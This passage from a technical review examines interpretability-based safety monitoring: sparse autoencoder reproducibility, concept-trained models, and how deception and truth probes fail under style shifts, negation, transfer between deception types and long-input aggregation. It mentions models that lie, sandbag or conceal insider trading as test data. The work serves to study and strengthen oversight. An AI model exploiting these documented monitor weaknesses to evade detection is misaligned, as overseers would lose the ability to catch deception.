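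Their count gives less weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active. If p_i is latent i's share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i·log p_i

Four latents with equal shares of the activation count as four features. If one latent has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6.

Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary's size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, the feature count levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing at every size they tested, as the autoencoder divided features into ever finer parts. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. The count therefore settles only with a suitable penalty, and nobody knows in advance which penalty suits a large language model. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing counts only between networks analysed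 with the same settings.

Curved features could keep the count from settling even with a reasonable penalty. Leask and colleagues mention that a group of GPT-2 latents for the days of the week trace a cycle. A feature like this, which takes up several dimensions instead of one direction, is called a feature manifold. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points around a circle. Although the circle spans only two dimensions, the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents each covered a shorter arc. If a real dictionary did this, its new latents would divide up a feature it already covered instead of finding new ones.

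Michaud and colleagues treat training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. If every feature is a single direction, one latent per feature is enough, and a dictionary of N latents finds the N most frequent features. For manifolds, suppose the frequency of the feature with rank r is proportional to r^(−(1+a)), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^(−b). The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

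- If b is larger than a, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If b is smaller than a, the number grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)), so the share of latents that find new features approaches zero.

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, a dictionary ten times larger finds only 6.3 times as many features. Even one manifold can limit how many features a dictionary finds. In a simulation where the most frequent feature was a manifold with a very small b and every other feature was a single direction, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

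Nobody has measured a or b for a language model's features, so whether real dictionaries behave this way is unknown, but there are reasons for some optimism. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength of a curved feature vary, as it plausibly does in real networks, the loss levelled off after few latents. The theory of quanta also implies a small a. If features in activations follow the same distribution as quanta, the theory's estimates of how fast importance falls with rank correspond to an a of about 0.08 to 0.24, and tiling would dominate only if b were smaller still.

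### Two dictionaries for one model

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be broken down further. Their experiments challenge the last two properties. Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

To compare two dictionaries, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder columns gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

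Two dictionaries trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each had 131K latents. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that adding more seeds would never bring this share to zero.

Some of the latents missing from other dictionaries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A team that trained one dictionary and treated it as complete could miss features like this one, depending on the seed.

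How much two dictionaries agree depends on how they are trained and how many latents they have. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of latent activations agreed more than TopK versions did, and earlier studies of smaller GPT-2 dictionaries trained with that penalty found over 90% agreement. Agreement rose with longer training but fell with more latents, so a larger dictionary can improve reconstruction while being less reproducible.

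The disagreement may matter less than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in similar form in another training run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. Although the individual unstable latents differed between runs, groups of them covered the same few dimensions each time.

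So two dictionaries may capture nearly the same information but divide it into different concepts. That is enough for reconstruction, but explaining the model in words requires the concepts to stay the same across dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Good scores also do not show that training found the model's own features. In a study cited by Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

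### A case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that a unique set of features may exist and that dictionaries recover it gradually. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M "atoms", and that every combination of K atoms occurs with enough variety. They then prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K directions at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M entries would sometimes need at least 2K directions.

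Their informal example is a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" would save space, but describing a tree on its own would then take a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" cover every case more efficiently.

Real dictionaries are too small to contain every atom. The main theorem of Peng and colleagues guarantees that a good dictionary of m latents closely matches every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the total frequency of all atoms ranked after m. If frequency falls with rank as r^(−β), the guaranteed number of atoms grows at least as fast as m^(1−1/β). Making the dictionary 32 times larger therefore multiplies the guaranteed number by about 5.7 if β = 2, but only by about 1.4 if β = 1.1. In simulations the autoencoders recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees,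 so the theorem is more useful as evidence that some features should persist than for predicting how many will.

They tested this on two embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. When they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. At most 15% matched with principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which activations vary most.

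These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, because a stable core of frequent features can exist even if most latents in a large dictionary change from one training run to the next. Seventy percent of 4,096 directions is about 2,900, or 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. Peng and colleagues also found that more frequent features were more likely to persist, as their theory predicts. But embedding models produce one vector for a whole text, and the theory has yet to pass the same tests on the token-by-token activations of models that write text.

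Learned dictionaries are attractive for a safety library because of their rare features, but those features are the most likely to depend on the seed. The features that stay stable across seeds are the ones people could most easily have listed themselves.

### The same recipe on larger models

Koriagin and colleagues made one of the few comparisons of a single training recipe across model sizes. They trained dictionaries with 32K latents, 32 of them active per token, on a layer near the middle of each of three Qwen3 models. The dictionaries explained 79.6% of the variance in the 1.7B model's activations and 74.3% in the 8B model's, with the 4B model in between. The unexplained share rose by about a quarter from the smallest model to the largest, from 20.4% to 25.7%.

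This is modest evidence that a dictionary of fixed size covers less of a larger model, since it comes from only three models and one layer in each. In Llama-3.1-8B, explained variance differed by 0.032 across early, middle and late layers, so the choice of layer could account for part of the 0.053 gap. If the gap is real, closing it could take a much larger dictionary and much more data. Quadrupling a 32K dictionary on Llama-3.1-8B raised explained variance by only 0.039 and took four times as many distinct activations.

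Agreement between seeds was also lower on the larger model in Paulo and Belrose's study, at 30% for Llama 3 8B compared with 42% for Pythia-160M. But the Llama dictionary had four times as many latents, and agreement fell as dictionaries grew even when the model stayed the same, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of dictionary size.

Explained variance, like coverage by importance, is a poor measure of how well a dictionary captures rare features. An autoencoder can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training activations, however long it trains on them. Koriagin and colleagues give the probability that a feature never occurs as (1 − p)^U, where p is the feature's frequency and U is the number of distinct activations, assuming the activations are independent. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens, this probability is 82% with 20 million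 activations and still 20% with 160 million. Reconstruction stopped improving noticeably at those amounts for the 16K and 128K dictionaries, respectively.

With a learned dictionary, researchers do not have to think of a feature in advance, but they still have to collect text in which it occurs.

### Concepts trained into the model

Developers can train a model to use a list of concepts instead of searching for concepts in a finished model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this at the company Guide Labs in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They extracted hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a classifier that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text. They used the same list for every model size, so their experiments test a fixed set of concepts with newly learned weights.

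The concept module sits between the last layer of the network and the weights that score possible output tokens. It splits the final activation into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for a much larger set of unnamed concepts, and ε is whatever remains. The output weights are linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions of k, u and ε. Unlike a probe's score, a named concept's contribution is therefore part of the calculation that produces the output.

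Several training objectives keep the parts separate. One trains the model to predict the named concepts in each stretch of text. Another trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones leave out, and a third discourages the two sets from carrying the same information. Training also randomly drops ε so the model does not learn to rely on it.

Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary language models and diffusion models, which fill in several masked tokens at once, across three orders of magnitude of training compute. In both kinds, models trained with more compute identified the named concepts more accurately, separated named from unnamed concepts better, and relied less on the remainder. The output tokens favoured by each concept vector also fitted the concept's name better. Increasing model size mainly improved the identification and separation of concepts, while adding training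 text mainly improved the match between names and tokens.

They then used the trends from small diffusion models to predict three of these measures for Steerling-8B, their largest model. One set of predictions used only the amount of computation, and the other used parameters and training tokens separately.

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
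|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from named and unnamed concepts | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and tokens, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The predictions were roughly right, but the two methods disagreed about whether the large model did better or worse than expected on two of the three measures. On the third, the match with tokens, it did worse than both methods predicted. Trends based on computation alone explained only 49% to 75% of the variation between training runs.

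The share of 0.876 combines the contributions of named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure coverage by the list of 33,000 alone. If the named concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, the unnamed concepts 6 and the remainder 1, the share is 7/8, or 0.875, although the named concepts contribute only an eighth. A rising share could therefore mean that the unnamed concepts are contributing more. These concepts still need labels, just as an autoencoder's latents do.

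The module's share of the parameters falls quickly as models grow, from 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues expect it to be less than 1% in frontier models. The share falls because the rest of the network grows while the list does not. If larger models need longer lists, it will fall more slowly.

It is harder to establish how much the module reduces performance. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the module's effect. In the scaling experiments, models with the module improved faster than those without it as computation increased. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the smallest models, in which the concept list takes up most of the parameters and limits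 performance. The results support the claim that the loss in performance does not grow over the tested range, but they probably overstate the benefit of scale.

Developers also have to include the module during training, so it can't explain models that already exist. The module describes only the final activation, leaving earlier layers as opaque as in any other model. It would miss a plan or a false belief that shapes an answer without appearing in that activation.

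### Descriptions without a concept list

Some readouts describe activations in the model's own vocabulary instead of using a list of concepts. Madsen and colleagues use a simple version to check their concept vectors. Much as Dravid and colleagues did with neurons, they score each of the 100,281 tokens in the vocabulary against a vector, then have a language model judge whether the highest-scoring tokens fit the concept's name. The same scoring works for any direction in the final activation, including unnamed ones.

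The vocabulary is itself a long but fixed list. It suits features such as "French" or "money" better than "this statement contradicts an earlier one", which no single token expresses. Directions from earlier layers are also harder to interpret this way because later layers change them before they reach the output.

A network that writes whole phrases can express more. Vitenko's network, which describes Qwen3-1.7B's activations in words, preserved 63% of their variance. Koriagin and colleagues' dictionary preserved 79.6% on the same model, though not necessarily at the same layer. This higher figure does not include the information lost when someone replaces the dictionary's 32 active latents with labels.

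## How probes fail when the inputs change, and whether size makes it worse

After a frozen probe is deployed, users bring up new topics, write in new styles and set new tasks, so the inputs become less like the probe's training data. Researchers call this change a distribution shift. Ordinary shifts can make a frozen probe fail even when nobody is trying to evade it.

### A cue that accompanies the concept

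Suppose a network's activations have two numbers. The first is 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one. The second is 2 for a wordy answer and 0 for a brief one. In the training data, every deceptive answer happens to be wordy and every honest answer brief. The average activations are then (1, 2) for deceptive answers and (0, 0) for honest ones, and subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives a probe with w = (1, 2).

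| Answer | Activation | Score with w = (1, 2) | Score with w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and wordy | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Honest and brief | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive and brief | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Honest and wordy | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 |

On the training data, the probe with w = (1, 2) has an AUROC of 1. If all four kinds of answer become equally common, its AUROC drops to 0.75, because it ranks honest, wordy answers above deceptive, brief ones. If only those two kinds occur, it drops to 0. The probe then still separates the two groups perfectly, but in the wrong order, whereas guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

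Training on all four kinds in equal numbers solves the problem because wordiness then varies independently of deception. The averages become (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their difference is (1, 0), which gives wordiness no weight. A cue that accompanied deception in every training example would still affect the weights.

Negation provides a real example of reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a study of how well truth probes carry over between tasks, reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while probes from middle layers worked well. Scores on affirmative statements alone would have given no reason to prefer the middle layers.

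### Information that stays readable

A probe could also fail because the new activations lack the information it needs. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found a different cause in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, to predict whether a model's answer was correct, and made the training data progressively less like the test data.

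Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is based on discarding answers, starting with those the probe rates least reliable, and tracking the average quality of the rest. A perfect ordering scores 1, a random one 0, and a worse than random one less than 0. The table gives results on Llama-3.1-8B for a small neural network that reads the middle layer's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens.

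| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The model's own probability for its answer, which requires no probe, scored 0.57 on short answers. The probe beat this only when it was trained on data from the same dataset it was tested on. On long answers, the model's probability was useless, at −0.01, and the probe was little better under any shift.

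When Stacey and colleagues trained and tested linear probes on each dataset separately, the probes still performed well. So the information was still in the activations, but its relation to correctness had changed. A team that refitted its probes on every new dataset would see good scores even if a frozen probe on the same model failed.

Some probe design choices matter much more when the inputs change. Across Llama and a Gemma model, probes that averaged over the answer's tokens scored 0.58 on familiar data, and probes that read only the last token scored 0.57. When the probes were trained on a different task, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09. Moving from the middle layer to the last reduced the score from 0.58 to 0.52 on familiar data, but from 0.25 to −0.05 when the probes were trained on a different task.

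The labels account for part of the failure on long answers. Stacey and colleagues mostly used an automatic measure of factual consistency to label how correct each answer was. When a language model judged the answers instead, the probe's score after training on many other datasets rose from 0.03 to 0.14. That is still less than half of the 0.33 it scored on familiar data with the same judge.

Probes for truth also change direction between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of probes from different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that related tasks formed groups. More similar probes did better on each other's tasks (correlation 0.59). This correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in performance, although the paper treats the difference in direction as the cause of failure. Two probes can point in different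 directions and both work, so low similarity alone does not prove that the model represents truth differently in each task.

### Eight styles on four sizes of Gemma

To test whether larger models make frozen probes more fragile, researchers have to refit the probe on each model, freeze it and change the inputs. Sachin Kumar did this in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, using Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, first with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to answer honestly, then with one to give a deliberately false answer. The probe read the activation at the last token of each answer.

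Kumar then added a style instruction to the system prompt, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." For each of eight styles, he collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers and applied the probe unchanged.

| Model | AUROC without added style | Average over eight styles | Lowest and highest style | Layer probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 | 0.499–0.820 | 8 of 26 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.542–0.865 | 33 of 34 |
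| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 | 0.566–0.672 | 23 of 48 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.429–0.544 | 27 of 62 |

The probes were almost perfect on every model until the style changed. On the 27B model, the probe then performed close to chance on every new style.

Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe learned. This fits the decline from 4B to 27B but not the result for the 1B model, which he describes as following style instructions poorly. If his explanation were complete, the 1B model's probe should have been the most robust, but it did worse than the 4B model's.

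The choice of layer could also explain the pattern. Kumar picked the layer with the best score on data without added styles, where many layers were nearly tied. Every layer past the first 30% of each model had an AUROC above 0.996. When he resampled the data for the 27B model, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61 of 62.

As a result, he probed the 4B model almost at its end and the other three between 31% and 48% of the way through. Comparing the four averages therefore does not isolate the effect of model size, because depth also varied. Later layers are not always more robust, since Stacey and colleagues found the final layer less robust than the middle.

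### How much varied training repaired

Kumar then trained the 4B and 27B probes on more varied data, adding answers in four styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the original training set. He tested the probes on the other four styles, and both were nearly perfect. He concludes that the decline with size is "entirely a training-distribution artifact".

For this experiment, however, he also moved the 27B probe from layer 27 to layer 34. A probe at layer 34 without varied training shows how much difference the move made. The next table gives averages over the four unseen styles in each experiment.

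| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, no varied training | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Retraining experiment, no varied training | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Retraining experiment, with varied training | 0.979 | 0.983 |

On the 27B model, AUROC rose by 0.498 in total, and about seven-eighths of that (0.436) came before Kumar added any varied training data. He attributes the difference between the two 27B probes without varied training to the layer. The 4B probe without varied training also improved, from 0.778 to 0.916. He doesn't explain why, so something else may have changed between the experiments.

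Whatever the reason, the difference between the two models had disappeared before the varied training began. The results therefore support the claim that a larger model does not have to make the probe collapse, but they do not establish Kumar's stronger claim that narrow training data caused the collapse he observed.

Varied training still reduced the remaining error on unseen styles by about three-quarters on both models. The largest gain was on sarcastic answers, where AUROC rose from 0.804 to 0.937 on the 4B model and from 0.793 to 0.932 on the 27B model. Kumar did not repeat the experiment on the 1B or 12B models, so it covers only the two ends of the apparent decline.

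### Lying and being told to lie

Depending on the model, between 29% and 41% of the responses Kumar labelled deceptive contained the correct answer, even though the system prompt had asked for a false one. The probes performed almost equally well on these responses and on apparent lies. On the 27B model, AUROC was 1.000 when the deceptive examples were apparent lies and 0.998 when they contained the correct answer. On the 4B model, the figures were 0.998 and 0.999.

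The check for lies was crude. It only searched for the expected words, so it marked one correct answer, World War II, as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". But occasional mistakes like this are unlikely to explain such similar scores. The probe appears to detect the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model goes on to lie.

A monitor of this kind could help spot deceptive instructions, but it could also flag a model that ignored the instruction and told the truth, and might miss one that lied without being told to. Varying the style doesn't remove the instruction as a cue, because the deceptive examples in every style follow an instruction to give a false answer. Kumar acknowledges that the probes trained on varied styles may simply detect the instruction more reliably. He ruled out one other cue, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the part of the activations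 related to it changed AUROC by less than 0.004.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence on context in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their training examples were true facts cut off five words before the end. A system prompt described the assistant as honest or deceptive, but the text the probe read was identical in both cases. They compared five probes that differed in how the weights were fitted and the tokens combined.

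One new test set used the same kind of contrast, with identical answers that were honest or deceptive only because of the situation in the system prompt. Four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on it, and the best reached 0.992. In a role-play test, where the situation stayed the same and the answer itself was either honest or deceptive, the best probe reached only 0.706. Both tests would come under the label "deception" in a library, but the probe is reliable only on the first.

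Probes for other behaviours lost less performance when the format changed less. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes for high-stakes situations on single requests written by GPT-4o and tested them on longer conversations between people and an assistant. The AUROC of all five probes fell by between 0.20 and 0.28, and the best scored 0.774. Bajwa and Poesio also trained sycophancy probes on subjects such as cities and translations, then tested them on arithmetic with the same template. The best probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.976 to 0.879.

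Even with that smaller drop, the probes may be relying on a cue, which is whether the reply repeats the user's claim. Sycophantic replies do this, and so do honest replies when the user is right. Such honest agreements made up 29% of the negative training examples, but Bajwa and Poesio did not measure whether the probes could separate them from sycophancy.

Kumar tested how well probes transfer between types of deception. Besides the instructed lies, he used answers given in role-play and answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. The table gives each probe's AUROC on the types it was not trained on.

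| Training data → test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
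| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Some of these probes rank the examples backwards. The 27B probe for instructed lies has an AUROC of 0.147 on contradicted beliefs, and reversing its scores would raise this to 0.853. The probe measures something that differs between honest and deceptive answers in both datasets, but in opposite directions.

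Kumar concludes that types of deception become more separate as models grow, but the averages rise slightly up to 12B and fall only at 27B. A second analysis in the paper gives different averages for what should be the same six transfers (0.711 at 12B and 0.602 at 27B), and Kumar doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both sets of averages drop from 12B to 27B, but one step in one model family is weak evidence for a trend.

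Layer choice does not seem to explain these failures, though it may explain the failures on new styles. In the second analysis, Kumar retrained each probe at the layer that worked best for the target dataset, and the averages fell slightly, to 0.663 and 0.574.

He also argues that deception can't be a single direction, because a probe restricted to the direction in which activations vary most had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80. But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data, so a useful direction exists but is not the one with the most variation. The failed transfers are better evidence that one deception probe cannot cover all three types.

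### Names that depend on the images

Libraries built from neurons can also contain misleading names, because the name researchers give a neuron depends on the images they use. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a neuron in a chest X-ray model that supposedly detects cloudy areas of the lung but actually responds to one hospital's markings. Its name would fit that hospital's images but could be wrong for other hospitals' images.

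Yan and colleagues tested how stable such names are by drawing 100 image sets at random from one collection, with repeats allowed, and naming neurons in ResNet-50 using each set. Some neurons received different names on different draws. Names from Network Dissection's fixed list were more stable than those from CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text. They recommend keeping a set of likely names for each neuron, adding the most frequent ones until the set accounts for 95 of the 100 draws.

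They also calculate how far a neuron's measured match with a concept can be from its true value. For AUROC, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

√( log(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

Here n is the number of images and ρ is the share that contain the concept. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.03 for a concept in half the images. For a concept in one image in a thousand, it is 0.43, which guarantees almost nothing. The formula gives a worst case, and real errors will often be smaller, but naming detectors for rare concepts reliably takes far more data.

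Both the formula and the experiment assume that new images come from the same source as the old ones. The names could change more if the images came from a different hospital or, in a text library, if the documents were of a different kind.

### Keeping the part that transfers

If a probe mixes a general signal with cues specific to its training data, researchers may be able to repair it by restricting its input. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-play deception and tested it on three other datasets. Two involve a model that conceals insider trading, and the third involves sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a safety evaluation.

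They first found the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most. Probes trained on the target datasets and limited to these directions had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950, so the directions contained the necessary information. They then built a smaller set one direction at a time, choosing whichever most improved the role-play probe's score on labelled target data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 directions on average. The probe's weights still came only from role-play examples, but it did nearly as well as a probe trained on the target.

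This shows that a transferable part exists, but it isn't a practical fix, because anyone with labelled target data could train a new probe. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values along each direction, describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. They kept the 19 directions that received the top rating twice.

| Test dataset | Full activation | Directions chosen by the language model | Directions chosen with target labels |
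|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The language model's choices recovered 78% of the possible improvement on the insider trading report but only 25% on sandbagging. The other insider trading dataset had little room for improvement because the original probe already scored 0.874.

A probe limited to the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the original. Looking at a probe's largest weights is therefore not a good way to find the directions that transfer, at least in this one model with one source of training data.

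Frozen probes can also keep working without repair when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses a task in which a prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds distracting text and then asks which action belongs to one of the nouns. A probe reads the answer from the activation at the end of the question. When the probe's answer differs from the model's output, the output is more likely to be wrong. The score for each output is the probe's confidence, made negative if the two differ.

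On six models, this score initially separated correct from incorrect answers better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.120 higher on average. Ravulapalli and colleagues then froze the probes and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. The score still beat confidence on every model under each change, by 0.100 on average. When they combined two changes, it still did better on five models. On the sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, it did worse than confidence, by 0.081 for one combination and 0.149 for the other.

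The design of the task probably helps. Each prompt pairs nouns and actions at random, so a noun gives no clue to its action and the probe has few false cues to learn. Real training data for deception or harm can rarely be controlled this closely. The measure is also relative, so an advantage of 0.100 could persist while both the probe and the model's confidence got worse.

Another option is to rely less on the probe when an input looks unfamiliar. Stacey and colleagues calculate R, the approximate share of training examples that lie closer to the centre of the training activations than the new input. They convert the probe's scores and the model's own probabilities to ranks, then give the probe's rank a weight of 0.5 − R and the model's rank the remainder. At R = 0.2, the probe gets a weight of 0.3, and from R = 0.5 upwards it gets none.

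On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, this combination scored between 0.57 and 0.61 under every shift, while the probe alone scored between 0.26 and 0.46. Under all but the mildest shift, the combination scored the same as the model's own probability, so the probe added nothing. On long answers, the combination failed because the model's probability was not a useful fallback.

### Size beyond one model family

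Results from other models suggest that size may help rather than harm. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe on an 8B model scored 0.706 on role-play, while an earlier probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.964 on the same data. Their attention-based probe for high stakes scored 0.755 on the test conversations, while McKenzie and colleagues had reached about 0.96 with a 70B model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size is the most plausible reason for both gaps, but they did not test a larger model themselves.

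McKenzie and colleagues did compare sizes, and Bajwa and Poesio report that the same type of probe scored 0.887 on an 8B model, 0.913 on a 27B model and 0.916 on a 70B model. The gain of 0.029 from the smallest to the largest is far less than the gap of about 0.2 on the conversations. Other differences probably matter more than size, such as the smaller training sample that Bajwa and Poesio used.

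Comparisons across model generations have a similar problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a truth probe's success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. It examines Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters alongside Llama-3.1-70B. Because the largest model also belongs to a later generation, any difference between it and the smaller models could come from its training instead of its size.

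The Gemma 3 experiment is the most direct remaining comparison of robustness within one family, but its result depends on the layer. With the original layers, the 27B probe did much worse than the 4B probe on new styles. In the retraining experiment, the two did equally well even without varied training data. Kumar says that other families, such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3, need testing before anyone draws a general conclusion about size. A fairer test would try every layer of each model, use some of the new styles to choose the layer, and measure AUROC on the remaining styles.

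## Combining probe scores across tokens and layers

Changes in style or topic alter the scores a frozen probe gives to individual tokens. A longer input can cause errors even when those scores are just as accurate, because the aggregation rule has to combine more of them into one result. Researchers have tested how well fixed rules work as inputs grow from a few hundred tokens to about a million and, less often, as the model grows.

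### Five rules for many tokens

Each rule turns the scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ of an input with n tokens into one number.

| Rule | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n | Harmless text outweighs a short harmful passage |
| Exponential moving average, then maximum | e_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·e_{j−1}, then the highest e_j | A single stray score can cause a false alarm |
| Attention weighting | Σ a_j·s_j, where a_j = exp(r_j)/Σ exp(r_i) | The weights spread out as n grows |
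| MultiMax | The highest score from each head, added together | Every head can pick a stray token |
| Maximum of rolling means | The highest average over any w consecutive tokens | Evidence scattered across the input never fills a window |

An attention probe takes a weighted average of the token scores, using a second number for each token, r_j, to set how much that token's score counts. It usually has several heads, each with its own weights, and adds up their results. MultiMax keeps the heads but replaces each weighted average with a maximum over tokens.

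McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used the plain version of the last rule. Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention, so that some tokens count more than others within each ten-token window. Their attention, MultiMax and rolling-means probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, so they are not linear.

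### What length does to each rule

Suppose a probe scores each harmful token 5 and each harmless token −1, and the monitor flags any input whose combined score is above 0. Suppose an input contains twenty harmful tokens in a row. For the attention rule, suppose also that r_j is 5 higher for harmful tokens than for harmless ones.

| Rule | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
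| Mean | 0.2 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Attention weighting | 4.84 | 0.38 | −0.98 |
| Maximum of rolling means, w = 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean rule catches the passage in the shortest input and misses it in the other two. Attention delays the problem because each harmful token counts 148 times as much as a harmless one, but beyond about 15,000 tokens the harmless tokens together still outweigh the harmful ones. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this is unavoidable if the values of r_j stay within fixed limits, because every token's weight must then shrink in proportion to 1/n.

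One remedy is to divide r_j by a number called the temperature, since a lower temperature puts more weight on the top tokens. But the right temperature depends on the input's size. In a task on tables of cards, *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports that the best temperature for 8 cards failed at 48 cards or more. Lowering the temperature as the number of competing pairs of cards grew worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

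Taking the highest token score avoids dilution but increases false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ. That is about 1% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 100,000. Keeping it at 1% for a million tokens would require a per-token chance of about 1 in 100 million. In practice, false alarms probably cluster because neighbouring tokens share a context, so the risk should rise more slowly.

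Smoothing can keep a stray score from setting off an alarm if it covers enough tokens. After a long run of −1s, a single score of 5 lifts a moving average with α = 0.5 to 2, which still sets off an alarm. A ten-token window with the same score averages −0.4, too low to set one off. But if the twenty harmful tokens were at least ten tokens apart, every window would average −0.4 or less, and the rule would miss them all.

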